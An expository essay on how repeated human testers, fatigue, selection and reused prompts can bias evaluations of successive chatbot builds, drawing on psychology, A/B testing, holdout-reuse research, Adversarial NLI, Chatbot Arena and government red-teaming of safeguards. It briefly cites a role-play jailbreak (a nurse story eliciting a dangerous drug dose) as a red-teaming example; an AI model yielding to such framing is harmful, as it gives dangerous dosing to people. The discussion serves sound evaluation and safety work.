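Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, had participants complete the same 12 tasks twice. The first time was part of Many Labs, a large project to repeat earlier psychology experiments, and the second was a few days, a week or a month later. Effect sizes, which measure how much the groups in an experiment differ, were markedly smaller the second time. They shrank most when people switched conditions, meaning that they saw the version of the task that another group had seen the first time.

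This is probably because people remember the first version and adjust their answer to the second. If someone has learned that a surgery has a 90% survival rate, a later question about its 10% death rate may have less effect on them. The nearest equivalent in chatbot testing is to give half the testers one build and half another, then swap the builds in the next round. Their memory of the first build could make the difference between the two look smaller than it would to new testers. This could lead a developer to think that a harmful change made no difference, though it doesn't generally make either build look better.

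Psychology experiments are only partly comparable to chatbot tests. The experiments often rely on participants not noticing what is being compared, but a wrong answer about the capital of Australia is still wrong however often someone has tested the model. Remembering earlier rounds seems likely to affect judgments of tone or helpfulness more than judgments of factual accuracy.

Even crowdworkers who are new to a model may have done the same kind of task many times. Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014), in *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, found that workers on online platforms were likely to take part in several related experiments.

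Online companies have met similar problems on a much larger scale. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, sorted users into fixed groups and reused those groups in one experiment after another. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment with very surprising results, in which even measures unrelated to the change had moved. When the team repeated it with a larger sample, many of the effects disappeared. The team traced the problem to users who were still affected by an earlier experiment.

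To see how long such effects last, the company compared two groups for 7 days while both had the same version of the site. It then gave one group a changed version for 47 days, switched the change off, and kept comparing the groups. They still differed in how often people used the search engine, and the difference faded only in about the third week. In another experiment, a bug had given users a very bad experience, and even after three months their behaviour had not fully returned to its earlier level.

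The participants were ordinary search engine users who weren't looking for faults or writing reports, so the findings apply most directly to A/B tests of chatbots, where a developer might easily assign the same users twice. They apply more tentatively to paid testers. Three weeks is longer than many gaps between rounds, so a short break may not remove the effect of earlier rounds, particularly if an early build was very bad.

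Kohavi and colleagues also found that many apparent trends were noise rather than changes in the users. Effects rarely reversed as users got used to a change, and the researchers couldn't find one experiment in which a statistically significant result did. In a three-week experiment on a change with no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that should contain 95% of final results. As more data arrive, the running average drifts back towards zero, and the people who built the feature tend to conclude that users are warming to it. A round with 30 testers has far less data than an experiment at Bing, so its counts can easily rise or fall without any change in the testers or the model.

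### Tiredness and strain

Labelling data for AI systems resembles testing because people make many small judgments in a row. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) used records of people who each named the objects in 200 pictures. Accuracy averaged 94.9%, but some people's performance changed a great deal during the session. One person was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then declined sharply. Another improved at the start, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, and declined in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers picked these people because their drift was so clear, so the examples are little evidence of how common such drift is. They do show that practice and fatigue can affect the same person within one sitting.

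Fatigue may also build up over several batches of work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts, and their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. The increase was clear for two of them and weaker for the third. Agreement also fell most steeply in the later batches, which fits the idea that they had stopped considering each text separately. A tired chatbot tester might similarly mark one answer after another as acceptable.

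Red teaming adds the strain of reading answers that are meant to be offensive or disturbing. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the session. Distress rose on average by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. Negative feelings rose by a similar amount, and participants felt that others saw their group less favourably. Positive feelings and personal self-esteem didn't change significantly.

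Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers. One described a pounding heartbeat and began to accept the discriminatory answers instead of contesting them. Even so, 14 thought 45 minutes was too short, and participants found a sense of purpose in several aspects of the work. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that someone who asks for another session was unaffected by the last one.

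The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from doing a demanding task under observation. The researchers also excluded seven applicants who seemed at higher risk, which probably made the average reaction milder. Nobody came back for a second session, so the results can't show whether strain builds up or fades as people get used to the work. Either change could affect the evidence, because a distressed tester may stop before reaching the worst answers and a hardened one may no longer think them worth reporting.

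Strain could also affect who returns. Participants who were more sensitive to bias tended to have more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49. If the most sensitive people are also the first to leave, a developer will lose some of its best testers and the next build will look better. This is only a possibility, because a correlation among 20 people is very uncertain and the study didn't follow anyone to a later round.

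### Who comes back

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, has published separate results for returning and new participants. Its experiments measured how AI tools affect the speed of experienced software developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and chance decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. (A 95% confidence interval is a range made by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time.)

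METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Chance could easily have produced the gap between the returning and new developers. Their intervals overlap widely, and a rough calculation from them puts the gap at about one standard error. Even a real gap would not necessarily mean that the returning developers had learned to use AI better. It might reflect the kind of developer who agrees to return, or the projects, since the new developers came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature.

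Selection was another problem. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for this reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these. METR concluded that the results were unreliable and probably understated how much AI was helping.

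This experiment studied productivity, not successive builds of a chatbot, but the problem of people choosing their own tasks applies quite directly to testing in rounds. If testers bring their own work to each round, they may stop bringing the kind of spreadsheet that the first build ruined. The second build will then look better, even if every tester returns and judges it fairly.

This sort of problem can persist even in carefully managed government surveys. The US Current Population Survey, which provides the official unemployment rate, interviews households for four months in a row, leaves them alone for eight months, and then interviews them for another four. Each month's sample therefore mixes households at different stages. The households at each stage are meant to represent the whole country, so every stage should give about the same unemployment rate. But Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017),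 in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*, found that the rate varies systematically with how many months a household has been in the survey, and that estimates from earlier stages have risen sharply relative to those from later stages.

The difference has grown over time, and it increased suddenly after the survey's redesign in 1994. Krueger and colleagues think the rising share of people who don't respond is probably a significant cause. So some of the apparent change in people's answers may come from a change in who answers. A chatbot developer comparing the first and fourth rounds has the same two explanations to consider, usually with a far smaller sample and much poorer records.

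Long experiments on websites have a similar problem. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn about survivorship bias, in which the people still present at the end differ from those who started. They argue that such problems can affect the long-term results more than the real difference between the versions does. A month-long trial of a chatbot could have the same weakness if users who find it useless stop opening it.

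### What remains unmeasured for chatbots

None of these studies compared people who had tested earlier builds of a chatbot with new testers on the same build. To measure the effect of repeated testing, researchers could recruit 200 people, randomly choose half to test the first two builds, and then have all 200 test the third. If few people dropped out, a difference between the halves on the third build would show the effect of the earlier testing. Comparing returning volunteers with new recruits would be easier, but any difference could also reflect the kind of person who comes back.

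Without such an experiment, nobody can say whether returning testers would typically report 10% more faults than fresh ones or 30% fewer. The difference may well vary with the type of fault. Practice could matter most for jailbreaks, and familiarity for flattery or an irritating tone. The difference may also depend on whether the testers are experts or crowdworkers, how many rounds they have done, and how long ago they last tested.

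The effect on release decisions is even less certain. To estimate how returning testers change the *miss rate*, the share of unacceptable builds that a round of testing passes, researchers would need to give new and returning testers the same builds, already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. Comparing the number of reported faults wouldn't be enough, because fifty extra complaints about tone might change no decision, while one missed fault in medical advice could lead a developer to release an unacceptable build.

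## How fixes and training data become fitted to the testers

Even if testers never practised, tired or changed their standards, their results could still mislead a developer who keeps changing the model to satisfy them. The developer may end up with a fitted fix, which works for these testers but not for other people who run into the same kind of fault.

### From a complaint to a passing test

Take the tester who got a chatbot to reveal a dangerous drug dose by asking for a story about a nurse. The tester reports the prompt. The developer writes a good response and adds the pair to the training data. One example won't change much, so the developer has a language model write 500 similar prompts, with paramedics and pharmacists in place of the nurse, and trains on those too. The original prompt also becomes part of the automatic tests that every later build must pass.

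The next build passes the automated test. When the tester comes back with a story about a vet, the build refuses that as well, and the tester reports that the problem has gone. The test and the tester's report both go back to the same prompt, so they are not the two independent confirmations they seem to be. The build still gives the dose to somebody else who asks for it as the answer to a quiz question.

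Most fixes are probably fitted to some degree. Suppose that a share q of customers' failures come from attempts like the testers', and that the fix removes a fraction a of those failures and a fraction b of the others. The testers see failures fall by a, while customers see them fall by

q·a + (1 − q)·b

If q is 0.3, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, the testers see a 90% fall and the customers see a 41% fall. The choice of testers matters less as b gets closer to a.

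Some repairs should have a high b because they deal with the cause. The program that stops GPT-4o from imitating users only compares the output voice with the approved ones, so it should work about as well for people who never tested the model. OpenAI reported that it caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voices in internal tests. Flattery and medical advice have no comparable list to check against, so the developer has to teach the model largely by example, and many of the examples come from testers.

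### How developers reuse testers' prompts

OpenAI has described parts of this process. Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning red teamers' prompts into repeatable tests, because human red teaming is slow and expensive. Red teamers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found weaknesses involving misinformation, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write more prompts based on theirs for use in automatic tests. In DALL-E 3, a language model passes each request to the image generator. Another program based on GPT-4 checked whether the language model refused forbidden requests or rewrote them adequately.

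Such a test is useful for noticing when an old fault returns. But synthetic prompts make a test longer without adding many new ideas. Suppose 40 seeds produce 100 variations each, and the results for two variations of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5. The 4,000 prompts then give about as much information as

4,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 79

independent prompts. Even those 79 only represent the kinds of request that the original testers thought of.

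It is less clear how often testers' prompts become training examples. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the synthetic data it based on the GPT-4o findings for training, tests or both. Ahmad and colleagues say that early findings might inform post-training, which could mean anything from a change in priorities to copying the prompts. But Meta did train Llama 2 on its red teamers' data.

### Why a reused test stops predicting

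A model can become fitted to a test without being trained on it if the developer keeps using the results to choose what to do next.

Machine learning researchers usually test a model on a *holdout set*, data kept out of training. The score is a fair estimate of performance on new data as long as the model was made independently of the holdout set. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes how competition teams lose this independence when they submit a model, see its score, change the model in response and submit again. Their scores can then keep rising while their models' performance on new data stays the same. Hardt warns of the same danger when a company repeatedly uses an internal benchmark to choose improvements before deployment.

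The effect can be large even in one round of choosing. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate builds, each of which would handle 80% of all requests correctly, and tries them on 200 prompts. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the builds' errors are unrelated, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 1.87 standard errors above 80%, or 85%. The winning build would still score about 80% on new prompts, because its five-point gain is due to chance. Closely related builds tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes this effect smaller.

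Public leaderboards have a similar problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and estimated that this kind of selection inflated the top score by more than one percentage point on 7 of them.

Repeated choices can do more damage, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in the paper behind Hardt's post. They generated 20,000 artificial items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by chance, so no method could predict the labels of new items more than 50% of the time. They put half of the items in a training set and half in a holdout set. A simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training set and kept those that predicted it in the same direction in the holdout set. The analyst then combined 500 of them to predict the labels in the same holdout set, and was right over 63% of the time.

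A rough calculation shows where the 13 points came from. In a holdout set of 10,000 items, an irrelevant attribute typically has a chance correlation of about 0.01 with the label. Checking tends to keep the attributes with higher chance correlations, so the survivors might average 0.015. Over 500 attributes, these correlations would add up to 7.5, against random variation of about √500, or 22.4. That is enough to predict the label correctly 63% of the time. The score was inflated because the attributes had been chosen partly by using the same holdout set.

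A developer does something similar by asking the same forty people about each of thirty small changes and keeping the ones they like. Some will be real improvements, but the developer will have kept others because of luck or these people's particular habits.

### The reusable holdout

The simplest remedy is to collect new data for each test, but this is expensive. Dwork and colleagues instead put a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can study the training data freely but can use the holdout set only by asking the program to check a result.

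Suppose a developer has 1,000 practice prompts and 1,000 held-out prompts, and the program has a threshold of four percentage points, which it varies slightly at random:

- One build handles 90% of the practice prompts and 89% of the held-out ones. The gap is below the threshold, so the program just returns the practice score, 90%. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
- Another build handles 97% of the practice prompts and 88% of the held-out ones. The gap is too large, so the program returns the held-out score with a little random noise, perhaps 87.3%. The developer learns that most of the apparent gain was specific to the practice prompts.

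The noise makes it hard to tell how any single held-out prompt affected the answer. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. A developer who learns almost nothing about individual prompts can't easily fit the model to them. In the experiment with random labels, the program prevented the false result. The number of misleading results the program can catch before the holdout set stops being reliable grows roughly with the square of the number of items in the set.

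*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a companion paper by the same researchers, analyses an even simpler restriction, in which the program answers only yes or no. In that case, k answers can produce at most 2ᵏ different histories. If the chance of a misleading final result is at most β for any one history, it is at most 2ᵏβ overall. With ten answers and a β of one in a million, that is about one in a thousand. A developer that learns only whether each build passed therefore reduces its test's reliability much less than one that reads every failed conversation.

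A group of people is a poor substitute for a holdout set, partly because the guarantee for the program with the threshold assumes independent random items. Three thousand prompts from 30 people reflect only those people's habits, so they may behave more like a few dozen independent items than 3,000. If the 30 are volunteers, they aren't a random sample of customers either. The program could then accurately estimate what these volunteers would think of a build and still be wrong about everyone else.

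Testers can invent new prompts in each round, which is an advantage because the developer can't train on a prompt that nobody has written yet. But the developer can still fit the model to the testers' usual topics and wording.

The biggest difference from the reusable holdout is that a developer needs to know what went wrong. A developer can't learn from a score of 87.3% that the model invents drug doses, so hiding the conversations would defeat the purpose of an exploratory round. A confirmatory round could work more like the reusable holdout, with an independent group reading the conversations and giving the developer only a verdict.

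### Models that learn the writer

The best evidence on whether models become fitted to particular people comes from datasets of language puzzles written by crowdworkers. Researchers train a model on most of the examples and test it on the rest. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested models on examples from people who had written none of the training examples.

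The researchers used BERT, a small language model by today's standards, and three datasets. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each dataset, the researchers trained the model without any examples from five of the less productive writers, then tested it on those writers' examples. They did this for five such groups and compared each result with the result from a random split of the same size.

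| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Change in accuracy on unseen writers, across five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 12.4 to 23.3 points lower |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 9.5 points lower to 6.5 higher |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 4.6 points lower to 2.5 higher |

The OpenBookQA groups were small, with roughly 45 to 130 questions each, and results varied a lot between training runs. Still, accuracy fell for all five groups. Results on the larger datasets were mixed, so a model doesn't always do worse on questions from new people.

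Geva and colleagues checked whether some writers' questions were simply harder. They took each of the most productive writers in turn, left that person's examples out of training, and then moved 10% to 30% of them back in, keeping the total amount of training data the same. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly changed in MNLI. A few examples from the same person shouldn't have helped that much if the questions were just hard, so the model was learning something about how each person wrote.

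A developer that trains on a tester's first batch of prompts and tests on the second could see a similar improvement. A modern chatbot starts with far more knowledge of language than BERT had, so it probably depends less on any one person.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, came closer to testing in rounds. The task was the same as in MNLI. Crowdworkers saw a passage and tried to write a statement about it that the model would misclassify. They saw the model's answer after each attempt and had up to 5 tries per passage in the first round and 10 in later rounds. Other people checked that the statements the model misclassified were fair. The researchers then trained a new model on the data and ran another round against it.

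Confirmed errors fell from 18% of the examples in the first round to 8% in the second, and were 9% in the third, which used more varied passages. The kinds of error also changed. More than a third of the test examples from the first round involved numbers or dates, but far fewer did by the third. The likely reason, according to *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), is that training on the first round's data should make a model better at numerical examples, so the writers then had to find other ways to fool it.

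The researchers also reserved some writers for testing, so none of their examples entered the training data. This makes it possible to compare progress on the whole test set with progress on people the model had never learned from. The results for BERT were:

| Training data | Accuracy on the full test set | Accuracy on the reserved writers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier datasets only | 19.8% | 19.9% |
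| With round 1 added | 35.0% | 34.2% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 44.6% | 43.2% |
| With all three rounds added | 50.5% | 46.3% |

Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, and it is small compared with the improvement. BERT gained 30.7 points overall and 26.4 on the reserved writers, so about 86% of the gain carried over to them. This counts against the idea that repairs learned from one group are mostly useless for others.

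The gap between scores on the full test set and on the reserved writers' examples grew from zero before the new training to 4.2 points after it. Other models trained on all three rounds had gaps of 3 to 5 points. There was no gap before the new training, so the reserved writers' examples don't seem to have been harder to begin with. The full test set includes those examples, so the gap between the reserved writers and everyone else must be somewhat wider than the table shows.

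New kinds of fault were a bigger problem than new writers. Training BERT on the first round's data raised its accuracy on that round's test from 0% to 44.2%, but on the third round's test only from 28.8% to 29.3%. The comparison is harsh because the first test consisted entirely of examples BERT had got wrong, and the third of examples that had fooled stronger models already trained on the earlier rounds. Even so, someone who looked only at the first test would have badly overestimated how much the training helped with the examples people wrote later.

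Adversarial NLI used about 163,000 training examples. A developer repairing a chatbot from a few hundred reports has much less variety to learn from, so its fixes may carry over less well. But they may carry over better if its staff work out why each fault occurs instead of relying only on the examples.

### Training on crowdworkers' preferences

Some developers have made repeated human feedback part of training. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early example. Crowdworkers talked to a chatbot and chose the better of two answers. Anthropic used their choices to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used those predictions as the reward for training the chatbot.

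The preference model's predictions became less reliable as the chatbot improved. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the model had learned from the original chatbot's answers, which were mostly not very good, so it had little basis for judging better ones. Anthropic therefore had crowdworkers choose between the improved chatbot's answers, retrained the preference model on their choices, and trained a new chatbot, repeating the process roughly every week. It gave the crowdworkers several versions of the chatbot at once, which helped keep the data varied.

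Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting chatbots to those trained on a fixed set of choices, but crowdworkers had both supplied the training data and judged the results. If they liked longer answers more than customers did, for example, each cycle would have made the answers longer, and the crowdworkers would have rated them more highly. The experiment is more than four years old and shouldn't be taken as a description of how Anthropic trains its current models.

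### Testing many variants on a public leaderboard

A dispute over Chatbot Arena, the website where visitors vote between two models' answers, involves both luck and fitting. The site uses the votes to score each model. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many private variants on the site before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. When a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score tends to be too high, for the same reason that the best of 20 equal builds looked better than it was.

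Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The expected advantage was much greater in simulations, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it, about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points for 10 in a summary.

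LMArena, which operates the site, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that the simulation had used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fade as new votes arrived. It also said that any company could test several variants. If a company had tested more than 10 at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

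*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note criticising the simulation, distinguishes variants that come first by luck from those that visitors really prefer, and argues that finding the preferred variant is part of what a benchmark is for. The operators seem to have the stronger argument about luck, since new votes will gradually remove its effect. The blogger Simon Willison objected that their initial reply had skipped over the choice of which scores to publish. Hidden scores do make it harder for outsiders to judge how carefully a company selected its winner.

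New votes won't remove a preference specific to Arena visitors, though. If a company picks the variant these visitors like best, further visitors of the same kind will probably agree, but other customers may not.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. On 500 separate prompts from the site, the copies beat a fixed Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on data from the site therefore made the model much better at answering the site's kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable.

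LMArena fairly objected that a language model had judged the 500 answers, so the result doesn't show how human visitors would have voted. MMLU is also a poor measure of whether people would enjoy talking to a model, so customers elsewhere might have liked the change too. The experiment shows that training can raise one score without raising another, but it doesn't show that the improvement was worthless outside the site.

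### Google's separation of testers and developers

Developers can limit fitting by keeping some test material away from the people who change the model. In its reports on early Gemini models, Google distinguished development evaluations, which the model team used to guide its work, from *assurance evaluations*, which a separate group ran at major milestones using held-out prompts. That group gave the model team only general findings.

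Google's newer model cards describe a similar division for human red teaming. According to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, specialist teams outside the model development team do this work and pass on high-level findings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* also describes red teamers who are outside the development team.

If developers learn that a model gives risky medical advice in role-play but don't see the prompts, they have to address the general problem rather than just train the model to refuse a specific prompt, such as a story about a nurse. But they may struggle to reproduce a fault from a vague description, and each finding still influences the next build. If the same outside specialists test model after model, their habits may shape the repairs even if nobody on the model team reads their prompts.

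For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google updated the questions in its automatic safety tests, and says the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. Changing the questions makes it harder for a model to become fitted to them, but it also makes progress between models harder to track.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a stricter arrangement for a Gemini Flash Lite model. Its partners, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, run confidential tests inside a cryptographic "box" so that nobody can use the questions to improve a model's score beforehand. This suits a fixed list of questions, but when a tester makes up each question after reading the last answer, the protection depends more on who can read the conversation afterwards.

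## Choosing who tests in each round

A developer can fill a round with returning testers, new testers or a mix. Returning testers know the model and are easier to recruit, but new testers give better evidence about people who have never used it. The right balance therefore changes as testing moves from exploratory rounds to a confirmatory one.

### What returning testers offer

A tester who has used two builds can compare them, and might report that the new one is politer but takes longer to get to the point. A developer would struggle to learn this from two groups who each scored a different build out of ten. A new tester can also compare builds if the developer provides both in one sitting. Ahmad and colleagues describe testing software at OpenAI that shows several answers side by side, which would make this easy.

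Gradual changes are harder to notice in one sitting. A tester who has worked on the same novel with every build may notice that the chatbot's suggestions have become blander, while someone who first tried two of the builds that afternoon would probably see nothing wrong with either.

Returning testers also get better at provoking faults. By the third round, they know how to write a report that an engineer can use and what the developer wants the model to refuse. A newcomer may spend an hour documenting a refusal that the developer intended.

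Secrecy is another reason to invite the same testers back, since everyone who sees an unreleased model could leak it. Red teamers can also learn ways around a model's safeguards that would be dangerous if they spread. A small, stable group limits these risks. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access can give red teamers an unfair advantage in their own research or business, and inviting the same people every time gives them that advantage with every model.

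For some subjects, developers have few testers to choose from. As models become more capable, testers need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. Not many people can tell whether an answer about a virus would really help an attacker, and fewer still are available at short notice and willing to sign a confidentiality agreement. A developer that insisted on new virologists for every round would soon run out.

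### Repeated testing by two government institutes

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested successive versions of safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies published accounts of this work in September 2025 and argued that testers find more through continuing relationships than through single evaluations.

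According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025), UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The institute probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tested it again. These rounds continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in the product, in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and in the programs that watch for misuse. OpenAI also built configurations for the testers based on what they had already found.

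Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked before they tested the released product. The team found two security weaknesses and at first thought they would be useless to an attacker. Further analysis, which a team with only an afternoon might well have skipped, showed that they were dangerous, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that try to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic found that sustained work let the outside teams learn the system in depth and uncover more complex weaknesses. One discovery led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the individual problem. Restructuring has a better chance than a patch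 of working against people who never tested the system.

Anthropic uses returning experts but also runs public bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The programmes produce many varied reports from a wide pool of people, while the specialist teams find subtler problems. This supports using both groups, at least when the aim is to find faults.

The detailed accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in presenting their safeguards and partnerships well. UK AISI's short statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms the collaborations but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, does the same.

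Neither company reports giving the same version to a new team, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using returning testers. These testers were also highly skilled and had unusual access. UK AISI, for example, could use versions of OpenAI's models with some safeguards removed, read internal policy guidance, and test without risking an account ban. A new team with the same advantages might also have found a lot. The accounts also don't specify whether the same individuals returned, only that the same organisations did.

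OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a general way past the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. The testers had months of practice by then, so their difficulty is a good sign. But OpenAI had used their earlier attacks to improve its monitoring, so a team with different habits might have had an easier time.

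### What only fresh testers can show

Returning testers can't show how a first-time user would react, because they already know that the chatbot sounds equally confident when it is guessing. A new tester may believe a wrong summary of their lease. If many customers would do the same, the developer needs to know before release.

Fresh testers also haven't influenced the repairs. If they ask for a dangerous drug dose in their own way and the build still refuses, the fix probably works on more than the prompts that led to it. A returning tester's new prompts may resemble their old ones more than they realise.

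New testers can be experts or ordinary users, and the developer has to decide how many of each to include. New testers also spend part of each session learning what the model can do, so a round made up entirely of them may be a poor way to look for rare faults.

Most customers will have formed habits after a month with the product, and a one-hour test with new testers won't show how a build suits experienced users. One solution is to give new testers the final build for several weeks, so that they form their habits on the version customers will get rather than an earlier one.

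### Rules for medical devices and habits in game testing

*Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) non-binding guidance for manufacturers on testing whether people can use a medical device safely. Manufacturers carry out *formative evaluations* while the design is still changing, then a *validation test* on the final design. These correspond quite closely to exploratory and confirmatory rounds. If a manufacturer skips the formative evaluations and the validation test then reveals design flaws, the FDA treats that test as a formative evaluation.

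The FDA issued the current version of its human factors guidance for medical devices in August 2026, but most of its advice on participants seems to date from 2016. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the revision updated the definitions, changed the section on documentation and removed an appendix about reports. Emergo by UL, another consultancy, agrees in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) that expectations for validation testing haven't fundamentally changed.

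In the 2016 version, the FDA put most weight on choosing validation participants who represent the intended users. It recommended at least 15 from each distinct group, so a device for nurses and patients would need at least 30 people. Employees could take part in formative evaluations, although they might know the device too well or hesitate to criticise it. They could join validation only in rare cases, such as a device that only the manufacturer's technicians use. By this standard, an AI company could use its staff to explore a build but not to confirm that it was ready for customers.

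Participants should also have about the same training as real users, which means none if most users will get none. The FDA considers a validation test invalid if participants' training differs from what users will receive. This seems to count against using returning testers, since three rounds with earlier builds are a kind of training that users won't have had.

The FDA's advice on validation includes no rule about whether people from a formative evaluation may return for the validation test. When a device has too many critical tasks for one session, manufacturers may spread them over several sessions with the same participants. This applies to a single test of one design, so it doesn't settle whether people who have used an earlier design may return.

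How often a participant should use a device during testing depends on how people will use it in real life. The FDA gives an over-the-counter defibrillator as an example of a device that each participant should use only once, because a second attempt would not show how people use it in an emergency. If people use a device often and need time to learn it, participants may use it several times, and the manufacturer should record each use. A chatbot can resemble either device. Somebody who asks it about chest pain may have only one conversation that matters, while a programmer will use it all day.

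The FDA's recommended minimum of 15 people wouldn't be enough for most chatbots. The FDA based it partly on a 2003 study of 60 software users, in which groups of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems, and at least 90%. Groups of five found 86% on average, but the worst group found 55%. The study tested a conventional program, and the FDA's aim is to find and understand errors, not to estimate how common they are. If a chatbot fault affects 10% of users, there is a 21% chance that none of 15 people will encounter it, compared with 1.5% for 40 people.

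The FDA's approach to product updates is even harder to apply to chatbots. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA presentation to manufacturers, gives the example of a program that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but leaves the screens, instructions and users unchanged, it needs to submit only a short summary of its usability work. A chatbot's model produces nearly everything the user sees, so a new model changes the interface even if the buttons stay in the same place.

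Game developers often use each tester only once when they want to watch a newcomer play. They sometimes call this "Kleenex testing", after the disposable tissue. The tutorial for Age of Empires II, which had confusing instructions for making swordsmen, needed this kind of test. Studios also employ testers who play the same game for months to find obscure bugs or judge whether it becomes dull after fifty hours.

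### A schedule for 120 people

Suppose that a developer plans three exploratory rounds with 40 places each, followed by a confirmatory round with 60. It replaces half the testers after each exploratory round:

| Round | Fresh testers | Returning testers | Different people so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Exploratory 2 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Exploratory 3 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Confirmatory | 40 | 20 | 120 |

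Filling the 180 places would take 180 people if nobody returned, while the mixed schedule needs 120. If the developer reused people as much as possible, the same 40 could fill every exploratory round and then join 20 newcomers in the confirmatory round. This would take only 60 people, but two-thirds of the confirmatory group would have tested three earlier builds.

The developer should decide who leaves before it sees anybody's results. After the first round, it can draw 20 of the 40 testers at random to stay and replace the other 20 with newcomers. After the second, the 20 who stayed leave, the newcomers stay for one more round, and another 20 people join. By the end of the exploratory rounds, 20 people have tested only the first build, 20 the first and second, 20 the second and third, and 20 only the third. Nobody has tested more than two builds, and each new build has had 20 testers who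 also tested the previous one.

For the confirmatory round, the developer could draw five people at random from each of these groups. The 20 returning testers would have a range of experience, and the developer wouldn't be inviting back only its favourites. Their results can suggest whether familiarity makes a large difference, but 20 people are too few to reveal a small one. The 40 fresh testers provide the main evidence about new customers.

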